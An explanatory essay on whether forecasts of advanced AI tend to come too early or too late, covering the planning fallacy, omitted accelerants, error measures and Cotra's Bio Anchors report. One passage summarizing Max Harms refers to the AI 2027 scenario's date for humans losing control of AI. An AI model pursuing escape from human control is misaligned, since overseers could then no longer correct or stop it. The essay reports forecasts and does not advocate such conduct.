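# Planning Fallacy and Omitted Accelerants in Forecasts of When Advanced AI Will Arrive

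## Two opposite errors in forecasting when AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, such as the ability to do any job that people now do remotely. Most timelines are probability distributions over dates. The forecast dates can be too early or too late. Self-driving cars went into service years after the dates their developers had promised. Forecasters made the opposite error about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of its six problems, which was enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right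 and wrong*, had expected AI to need years longer.

Two biases could make AI timelines systematically wrong in opposite directions. The planning fallacy makes forecasts too early, meaning that AI arrives after the predicted date, while leaving out factors that speed up progress makes them too late.

### The planning fallacy and the inside view

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that a task will finish sooner than it does, even when similar past tasks overran. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied it for much of his career, made this error himself. His *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked the members to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and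 a half years.

Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but he then recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the current team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

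Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the two methods in this story. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, such as the chapters planned and the speed so far. The outside view is a forecast from how similar cases turned out, and those similar cases are called the reference class. A LessWrong reference page, *inside outside view*, gives the example of a person who can do 20 percent of a project in a day and so expects to finish in five days. If that person notices that all their earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, they would instead expect to take 30. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blame the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts, because forecasters who use it base their predictions on a plan or scenario and neglect the statistics of past cases.

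Fox's estimate of seven to ten years turned out to be right, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. His case is more general and depends on choosing the reference class well. That choice is fairly easy for textbooks but harder for advanced AI, because there are no known earlier cases of a civilization building it. Large engineering projects and steadily improving technologies are both candidate classes, and they suggest different corrections.

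Forecasters also disagree about which AI timelines the planning fallacy affects. *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue published on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, includes a debate about this between Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Cotra and Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's early dates left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the half-joking rule that things take longer than expected even after one allows for the rule. Kokotajlo replied that the law is basically the planning fallacy, and that it applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps but not to extrapolated trends. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a precaution.

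This helps Kokotajlo's position less than it might seem. He granted that scenarios in which AI arrives very soon look more like planning, while slower ones look more like trend extrapolation. He also said he had fallen for the planning fallacy himself, by assuming that some AI company would eagerly take the fastest route to advanced AI.

### Accelerants, blockers and unknown unknowns

A blocker is anything that delays a milestone, and an accelerant is anything that brings one forward. An accelerant is omitted if the forecaster leaves it out, and undersized if the forecaster includes it but gives it too little weight.

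The dialogue includes an example of an omitted accelerant. Cotra's influential model estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford that much. It did not account for AI systems speeding up AI research before they match human researchers, so Kokotajlo says he had to make his own "scrappy guess" at how to adjust for that. A later model by Tom Davidson included the effect, and Kokotajlo mostly used that model from then on.

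Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that may recently have underestimated an accelerant everyone in the group already knew about. Its model includes AI's contribution to AI research, but in August 2026 even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that this contribution would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then estimated from a report by the AI evaluator METR that the factor had reached 1.7, and they moved their forecasts sharply earlier. METR's own figures have a wide range, and no one will know for certain whether the older forecasts were too late until the milestones arrive.

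Unknown unknowns are influences on the date that the forecaster has not thought of. They are easy to confuse with the planning fallacy, as Kahneman does in his account of the textbook when he says the team's main failure was not allowing for unknown unknowns such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Kokotajlo separated the two in a comment under the 2023 dialogue, which is the source of the contrast between blockers and accelerants. He wrote that unknown unknowns should make people widen their distributions in both directions, because there are unknown potential accelerants as well as unknown potential blockers. He thought many people add probability only to the later dates, which he called "a huge mistake."

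Another commenter was not so sure about the symmetry. In this person's experience of civil engineering projects and bringing consumer products to market, the surprises had mostly been blockers. With Moore's law and the efficiency of solar panels, though, they seemed evenly divided or even weighted toward accelerants. The commenter asked what makes a field prone to one or the other. Kokotajlo answered that construction and product launches are exactly where the planning fallacy applies, so he thought the commenter had observed a fault in how people forecast rather than a fact about the world.

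That answer explains why projects overrun their estimates, but not why solar panels and chips should be different. Kahneman's explanation of why his textbook project ran late gives part of the reason. A big project can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to anticipate, but at least one of them is likely to happen. Surprises therefore delay projects on average, and a forecaster can estimate the delay from past projects without predicting any particular surprise, such as a divorce. A trend line already includes the average effect of past surprises, good and bad. Future surprises may not resemble past ones, but that is more a reason to widen the forecast's distribution than to shift it later.

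### How forecasters state a timeline

Forecasters usually summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Many forecasters also give the 10th and 90th percentiles, the dates by which they think the event has a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of having happened. The span between those two dates is the 80 percent interval.

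Another common summary is the mode, the single most likely year. In a timeline it often falls well before the median. An invented forecast made at the end of 2026 shows why:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 18% | 90% |
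| After 2050 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year in the forecast is 2028, but the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year. The median falls in 2030, and the 80 percent interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050. This lopsided shape is natural for this kind of question because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen arbitrarily far in the future. Erdil's late tail was extreme. His median was 40 years, but he gave a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175.

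Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can make the forecast look wrong when it wasn't, or make a real error look larger. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027. By then Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, they kept the scenario's dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing them would have been annoying. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that papers including the Guardian and the Washington Post had compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring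 from the modal year of 2027 makes the shift look about a year longer than it was.

Those estimates are out of date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers chose to slow down substantially.

### Measuring the direction of an error

Checking whether forecasts lean one way requires a measure that keeps the direction of each miss, such as the signed error, which is the actual date minus the predicted date. It is positive if the forecast was too early and negative if it was too late. When the forecast is a distribution, the median usually serves as the predicted date.

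Kahneman's team predicted two years and took eight, so the forecast was too early, with a signed error of 8 − 2 = +6 years. The dialogue contains an example of the opposite error. In November 2023, while sketching how the next ten years might go, Erdil wrote that "maybe AI systems can get gold on the IMO in five years," meaning the mathematical olympiad. The models reached that level after 20 months, or about 1.7 years, so the forecast was too late, with a signed error of 1.7 − 5 = −3.3 years. This score is rough because Erdil was making a passing remark, qualified by "maybe," and not giving a formal median.

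A six-year miss matters much more for a two-year forecast than for a hundred-year one, so forecasters sometimes divide the actual wait by the predicted wait instead of subtracting. On this measure, a perfect forecast scores 1, the textbook scores 4, and Erdil's olympiad remark scores about 0.3. In the dialogue, Erdil used such a ratio to criticize a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who by Erdil's secondhand account had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If it happened in 2037 instead, the wait would be 49 years rather than 22, and Moravec would be off by a factor of about two. Cotra had said that Moravec was looking "super good." She and Erdil may have disagreed partly because she was praising Moravec's method, which tied progress in AI to computing power, while Erdil was scoring his date.

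Both measures can be calculated only after the event. A third, the pace ratio, can be calculated earlier. It is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that a forecast or scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a ratio of roughly 0.65 for the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions, which they raised to about 0.75 by July as more data came in. A ratio below 1 means that progress has been slower than predicted, so the scenario has been too early up to that point. At a steady 0.65, the progress that the scenario predicts for one year would take about a year and a half. An early ratio can mislead, though, if progress later accelerates.

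None of these measures shows a bias when applied to a single forecast, because forecasters can miss badly without tending to be too early or too late. Suppose an event happens in 2030, and five people had predicted 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. They missed by six years on average, but their signed errors add up to zero, so their errors are noise. A second group, whose predictions all fell between 2024 and 2026 and averaged 2025, missed by only five years on average. This group was more accurate but biased, since every member was too early. Adding five years to its dates would have removed most of its error, while no such shift would have helped the first group.

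Even the second group might have been unlucky. A forecaster who gives well-judged probabilities will still see one event in ten arrive before the 10th percentile. A better test is to check many events, about half of which should arrive before their median forecast dates. If eight or more out of ten did, the forecasts look too late, because luck alone would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the ten events are independent, which AI milestones rarely are. One unexpectedly good training method can bring forward scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so ten early arrivals may result from only one or two surprises.

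Also, only questions with known outcomes can be scored. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament in September 2025, it had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, all of them short-range. Errors in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can be detected at different times. A prediction of human-level AI by 2020 has already proved too early. A median forecast of 2060 would prove too late if such AI arrived next year, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2060 has passed.

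## The case that AI forecasts are too early

Nobody can check the accuracy of most AI forecasts yet, so the case that they are too early rests on how people make them and on how slowly earlier technologies have spread. The oldest argument comes from psychology.

### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines, as Kahneman and Tversky observed in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which became a well-known paper in 1979. Their explanation, which Kahneman also gave for his late textbook, was that many unlikely setbacks add up. A contractor, for example, can finish a building on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. If ten possible setbacks each have an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about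 35 percent. A planner who pictures every stage going normally is therefore probably wrong. Planners who add slack rarely add enough, because they adjust too little from their first estimate.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students finishing honors theses at the University of Waterloo to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5, and only 29.7 percent submitted by the date they had predicted. Those averages exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

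Later studies in the same paper covered more ordinary tasks:

| Task | Average prediction | Average actual time | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| School work due soon | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37.1% |
| Chores and other personal tasks | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 42.5% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29.3% |

The students were on average 74 percent certain of finishing the school work on time, about twice the share who did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. Still, students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation for the theses was 0.77). A forecaster whose dates are all too early can therefore still be right about the order of events.

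Buehler and his colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 percent of the thoughts were plans, such as "I'll start it Tuesday, get as much done as I can." Only 3 percent were about things that might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past projects, most of them successes. When asked, the students could remember missing their own predictions, but they tended to blame temporary causes specific to the late project, which makes the old delay look irrelevant to the new project. They blamed such causes less when explaining a friend's lateness.

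Reminding people of the past was not enough to correct their predictions. In the computer assignment, some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and their predictions were still too early. Others recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if this assignment went the usual way and described how that might happen. This removed the overall bias, and their predicted and actual times both averaged 7.0 days. But their predictions were still typically off by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no help, because some students in this group were now too pessimistic.

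### A story without surprises

Like those students' plans, the *AI 2027* scenario proceeds step by step, with each step being the development that seemed most plausible after the last. In 2025 Max Harms argued in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, that this method produces the planning fallacy. Harms wrote that anyone who has planned a software project or a bike shed this way knows how far the plan can be from what happens.

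Harms listed several things that such a story leaves out, including tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan, a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal, and sudden regulation. Adding a few of them would make the scenario as odd as real history but its details less believable, since any particular event on the list will probably not happen. The most likely single story can therefore still contain too few surprises. Harms also claimed that surprises can delay AI by more than they can hasten it. A hardware breakthrough can bring AI forward by only a limited amount, while firm regulation or the collapse of civilization could delay it by far more.

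In a friendly criticism, Harms expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, and progress so far has been roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as fast as the scenario describes. Harms thought its likeliest date for humans losing control, late 2027, was only slightly too early, and put the median at around 2030 or 2031. The argument therefore applies mostly to people who treat the scenario's dates as its authors' median forecast. It also applies to the median only if the forecaster did not allow for disruptions such as wars and regulation. Kokotajlo's exemption for trend extrapolation, from the 2023 dialogue, only partly answers the argument, because a chip shortage or a new law can also change a trend.

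### Slow adoption

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world slowly even if the technology improves fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes much of the essay in order to dispute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attributed much of this slow adoption to safety, since a complicated model may fail in ways that its tests did not reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let an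 unsafe car practice freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted the headline figures on the use of new AI tools. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project answered that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, set the speed of adoption. Hospitals may hesitate for years over a sepsis tool, but a study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These surveys measured how many people used AI, not for how many hours, so they mostly don't address the point about working hours. The group expected the hours to rise quickly and thought they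 mattered less than who was using AI. In its account, the most important users are the AI companies, which face little regulation and can use each new model in building the next one.

Events since then have favored the reply on this last point. In the group's scenario, the US Defense Department did not sign large contracts with AI companies until late 2026. It signed $800 million worth in mid-2025, so the scenario, which has a reputation for predicting fast progress, was more than a year too late on this detail. And if AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, as Lifland and colleagues estimated, its developers were making serious use of it, though adoption in hospitals and courts could still have been slow.

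The two sides are also partly forecasting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because they expect benefits and harms to come from deployment. Their evidence can therefore show that a forecast of mass unemployment is too early without showing the same for a forecast of when a model will be able to do the jobs.

### Erdil's case for a longer wait

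Ege Erdil's median was 40 years in the 2023 dialogue. By 2025, when he made a fuller argument for long timelines, his median for automating all remote work had fallen to about 20 years. He still thought that people who expected it much sooner had not said which trend they were extending. Models had become more impressive, he argued, but nobody knew how impressive a model would have to be to do every remote job.

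Erdil preferred to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He estimated that jobs people could do from home paid about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil doubted that growth would continue at that rate, because internet companies' revenue had doubled every year on average during the 1990s but, after inflation, had doubled at most twice more since 2000. In the forecast he found most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the seventh takes more than eight years.

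Erdil reached a similar date by counting computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that human brains do well. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. That equals only four million human brains, if each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Erdil assumed. After 20 more years of falling prices, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains, and he thought it reasonable to expect AI's work to overtake people's at that point.

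Most arguments that advanced AI will arrive sooner depend on AI speeding up AI research inside the companies that build it. Erdil thought experiments would limit this speedup, because they need chips and real-world data as well as ideas. He saw about a 10 percent chance that progress in algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months of the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He did not expect any substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy.

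That last expectation now looks doubtful. The speedup of 1.7 is only an estimate and is far below ten, but it came while people were still doing most of the economy's work. The revenue argument has a different weakness, which is that if AI does a job for a tenth of the old wage, it could automate remote work long before its revenue matches the wages it replaces. Erdil's point that rapid growth usually slows down is harder to dismiss, and it would apply to other measures of AI progress too. But his own median moved nearly two decades earlier between late 2023 and 2025.

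### Planners and observers

The thesis students were predicting their own work. The head of an AI company who says when its next system will be ready is doing the same, but most people who publish timelines are observers of other people's projects. Buehler and colleagues also tested observers.

In that experiment, 123 other students acted as observers and predicted when the participants would finish the computer assignment. Each observer saw one participant's deadline and predicted date, along with that participant's plans, record on similar assignments, or both. On average, the participants had predicted they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, which was 1.3 days longer. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too long, and they were no more accurate than the participants.

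Observers thought about obstacles roughly four times as often as planners did, and they paid far more attention to past performance. But that record was a poor guide, because participants had said they usually finished about a day before a deadline and they finished this assignment much earlier. Someone who forecasts AI from the history of slower technologies could make the same mistake. The record was only part of the cause, however, since observers who saw only the plans also predicted a finish that was too late, by 1.2 days.

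This result conflicts with common advice. In *Planning Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken, arguing that such people are often much more accurate than the planners. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reviews two other studies, in which observers' predictions were too early. In one, people predicted how long novices would need for a task, and those with the most experience of it underestimated the most. AI experts may therefore forecast too early even as observers.

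Observers' forecasts may depend heavily on what they have read. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked students to write either a hopeful or a gloomy story about filing their tax returns, and to predict when they would actually file. The gloomy stories did not affect the students' predictions, even when the stories were plausible. Other students each read one of the stories and predicted when its writer would file. Readers of hopeful stories predicted dates about nine and a half days too early, and readers of gloomy ones predicted dates about seven days too late. If AI forecasters behave like these readers, a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* would make their forecasts earlier, and accounts of failed technologies would make them later.

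The pattern among AI forecasters looks somewhat like the one in the laboratory. Erdil noted that people in the industry usually expect much faster progress than outsiders do. His examples in 2025 were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything within two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a hundred. The computer assignment gives no reason to side with either group, since planners and observers missed in opposite directions by similar amounts. Industry insiders and outsiders are also not fully separate, since Kokotajlo was forecasting AI while he worked at OpenAI, and outsiders hear what company leaders predict. In the experiment, observers' predictions were later on average than planners' but still rose and fell with them.

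### Promoters' incentives

People may announce early dates for advanced AI because they benefit from doing so, which is a simpler explanation than bias. Buehler and colleagues noted that promoters of big construction schemes may deliberately understate the time and cost to win approval. AI companies have a similar motive. According to Erdil, OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it brought in until 2029, and a company in that position needs investors who believe the technology will pay off.

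Deliberate exaggeration cannot explain the thesis students, who had nothing to sell, or Kahneman's textbook team, whose members wrote their estimates down privately. Kahneman and Tversky also reported that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. Sincere optimism can also persist when people are rewarded for accuracy. Simmons and Massey (2012) promised sports fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a game. Even for $50, fans were much more likely than neutral participants to pick the fans' team.

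Incentives can also change what people honestly expect. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a telephone survey about tax returns. People who expected a refund, which gave them a reason to hurry, predicted that they would finish 12 days earlier than they did. The predictions of people who expected to owe money were only 4 days too early, and the two groups filed at nearly the same time. In another study, volunteers folded origami figures, and some were offered a cash prize for speed. Without a prize, the median prediction was 7.8 minutes and the median result was 8.8. With a prize, the medians were 5.0 and 7.8, so the gap nearly tripled. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that people enjoy expecting an easy task, and that a little optimism does them little harm. If so, a larger reward for finishing early makes it more pleasant to believe that one will.

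Prizes for accuracy have had less consistent effects. MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, had students predict how long they would take to solve word puzzles. In the first of two experiments, a prize for accurate prediction made their optimistic bias worse, mainly because they worked more slowly. The second experiment did not replicate this effect.

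For the heads of AI companies, then, incentives probably explain more than a general human tendency does, partly because money can strengthen the tendency. An announced date may be sales talk, a sincere hope encouraged by the prospect of money, or both. Neither explains much about forecasts made outside the companies. In 2025 Harms compared *AI 2027* with the forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can predict future events. On both, the most likely year for the site's version of advanced AI was about 2027 and the median was 2031, close to the dates company leaders were giving. Most of the forecasters there had no AI project to plan and no product to promote. They may have borrowed their dates from people who did, but they may also have had good reasons to expect advanced AI soon.

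## The case that AI forecasts are too late

Forecasters who think AI timelines tend to be too late argue that people allow for things that could slow AI down but forget or underrate things that could speed it up. Their evidence includes psychology experiments on exponential growth and the record of Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 report. The report's assumptions implied that the effective computing power behind the largest AI models would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew more than 10-fold a year.

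### Allowing only for delays

A numerical example illustrates Kokotajlo's point about unknown unknowns. Suppose a forecaster expects AI in 10 years, based on everything they know. Something unforeseen might halve or double the wait, so they give equal chances to 5, 10 and 20 years. Their median is still 10 years, but they now see a one-in-three chance that AI arrives in 5. A second forecaster, who considers only unforeseen delays, gives equal chances to 10 and 20 years. They therefore expect to wait 15 years on average and see no chance of AI arriving sooner than 10.

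Forecasters may allow only for delays because a late date feels responsible. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, who explained Bio Anchors to general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, thought its dates were more likely to be too late than too early, but he kept roughly the same dates because he preferred to err on the conservative side. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* criticizes a cruder version of this habit, in which people notice that a forecast might be wrong and conclude that life will go on as normal.

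According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra thought her model overestimated the chance of advanced AI in the near future, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found new methods by then. This makes some sense, since a new law can stop a project at once, while a new method takes time to discover. But useful methods can arrive within a few years. In 2024, four years after her report, companies introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering, and the length of the tasks AI could complete began to grow faster.

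Allowing for surprises in both directions need not move a forecast's median, so showing that the median is too late requires specific accelerants.

### How forecasts lose accelerants

The simplest way to omit an accelerant is to assume that research will continue at its past pace. In Bio Anchors, Cotra extended the trends in hardware and algorithms without modeling what drove them. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she suggested estimating how much progress research spending buys and then forecasting the spending. Profitable AI products would attract more money, so progress could outpace the old trends. Davidson's 2023 model included this effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how, in the model, impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, which speed up AI progress. That surge of investment had not yet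 happened when Davidson published the model.

Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder to include in a forecast. Yudkowsky objected to Bio Anchors partly because, if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. This argument doesn't require knowing what the new method will be, since AI arrives early whether existing methods succeed quickly or something replaces them. So far, existing methods have done well enough that Yudkowsky's dates look better than Cotra's, even though no replacement has appeared.

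A forecast can also be too late because it ignores AI's contribution to AI research. Cotra gives the example of a field that needs ten more years to build an AI scientist. If its researchers first build AI that speeds up their own work tenfold, they need only one year. By 2022 she had also decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, whereas she had previously imagined AI doing almost every remote job. Automating one field is easier, so this change alone moved her forecast earlier. Astral Codex Ten reports that when Davidson added AI's contribution to a model like Cotra's, the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

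These influences multiply, which is easy to miss when each is considered separately. Forecasters often combine them into a measure called effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If developers use 3.6 times as much computation each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 10.8-fold. Adding the two gains, of 260 and 200 percent, would give only 5.6-fold growth.

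The assumed growth rate makes a large difference to the forecast. If a milestone requires a million times the effective compute of today's best model, the wait in years is log(1,000,000) ÷ log(annual growth). This is 6 ÷ 0.602, or about 10 years, at 4-fold growth and 6 years at 10-fold growth. Underestimating the required compute by a factor of ten has a smaller effect, adding only 1.7 years at 4-fold growth and one year at 10-fold growth.

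### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue each series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that for a series following y = e^(bx), people answered roughly as if the exponent were βbx, with β usually below 0.2. With β at 0.2, and ignoring a small second correction in the formula, a person would expect a quantity that doubles at every step to grow 4-fold over the next ten steps, when it would actually grow 1,024-fold. Showing people more of the series did not improve their estimates.

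Later experiments found the same bias but also ways to reduce it. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), only about a quarter of the people who saw the series as numbers answered correctly, but people did considerably better with shrinking quantities than growing ones. During the coronavirus pandemic, 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* each extended 20 graphs of an epidemic. They badly underestimated the growth on ordinary scales but came close on some graphs with logarithmic scales, where exponential growth looks like a straight line. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), people made much smaller errors when the researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of its rate.

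Simple reminders can help too. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told some Americans that cases were doubling every three days, and this improved their estimates of how the virus had spread. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, people with advanced mathematical training also make the error, so training does not reliably prevent it.

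These experiments are weak evidence about someone who calculates growth with a spreadsheet, as Cotra did. They may be more relevant to superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, about 30 superforecasters predicted how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that many forecasters estimated the current cost and added a modest multiplier. The superforecasters' median was $35 million for 2024, and their forecasts implied that the cost would then double every 8.4 years until 2050.

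At that rate, the largest experiment in 2050 would cost about $300 million. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train, according to an Epoch estimate mentioned in the comments on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). By that estimate, spending passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure 25 years early. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, it gave a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. But the superforecasters did not accept the rest of Cotra's model, and their own dates were even later.

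### The Bio Anchors report

Cotra published a draft of Bio Anchors in September 2020. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by making the economy grow ten times faster. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that earlier forecasters had expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because someone would still have to find the right program to run on that computer. In modern AI, finding the program means training, so she based her model on the computation needed for training.

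She estimated the requirement from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. For reference, OpenAI used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020.

| Basis of the estimate | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
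| Brain-sized model, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All animal brains since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The feedback times are the longest in each range. They matter because training takes many attempts, and slow feedback on whether a change to the model has helped makes each attempt take longer.

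To estimate when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra forecast three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Every two to three and a half years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's economy.

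Together, these assumptions gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise.

### Where Cotra's assumptions went wrong

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten drew on Crox's work to compare Cotra's growth rates with those Epoch had measured. The figure below for Cotra's physical computation is implied by the other two.

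| Annual growth | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's largest mistake was to greatly underestimate an accelerant she had included, progress in algorithms. This accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she expected researchers to find it easier to improve at a narrow test than at something so broad.

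Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction. Researchers had already made most of the available gains on the easy task of matching an old image recognition system, while the most advanced models had much more room to improve. But even without the adjustment, she would have assumed only 1.7-fold growth instead of 3-fold. She had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

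The rest of the gap came from physical computation. Cotra was close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centers. But she omitted a third factor, the length of training runs. Developers were training their largest models for longer each year, which increased total computation even with the same number of chips.

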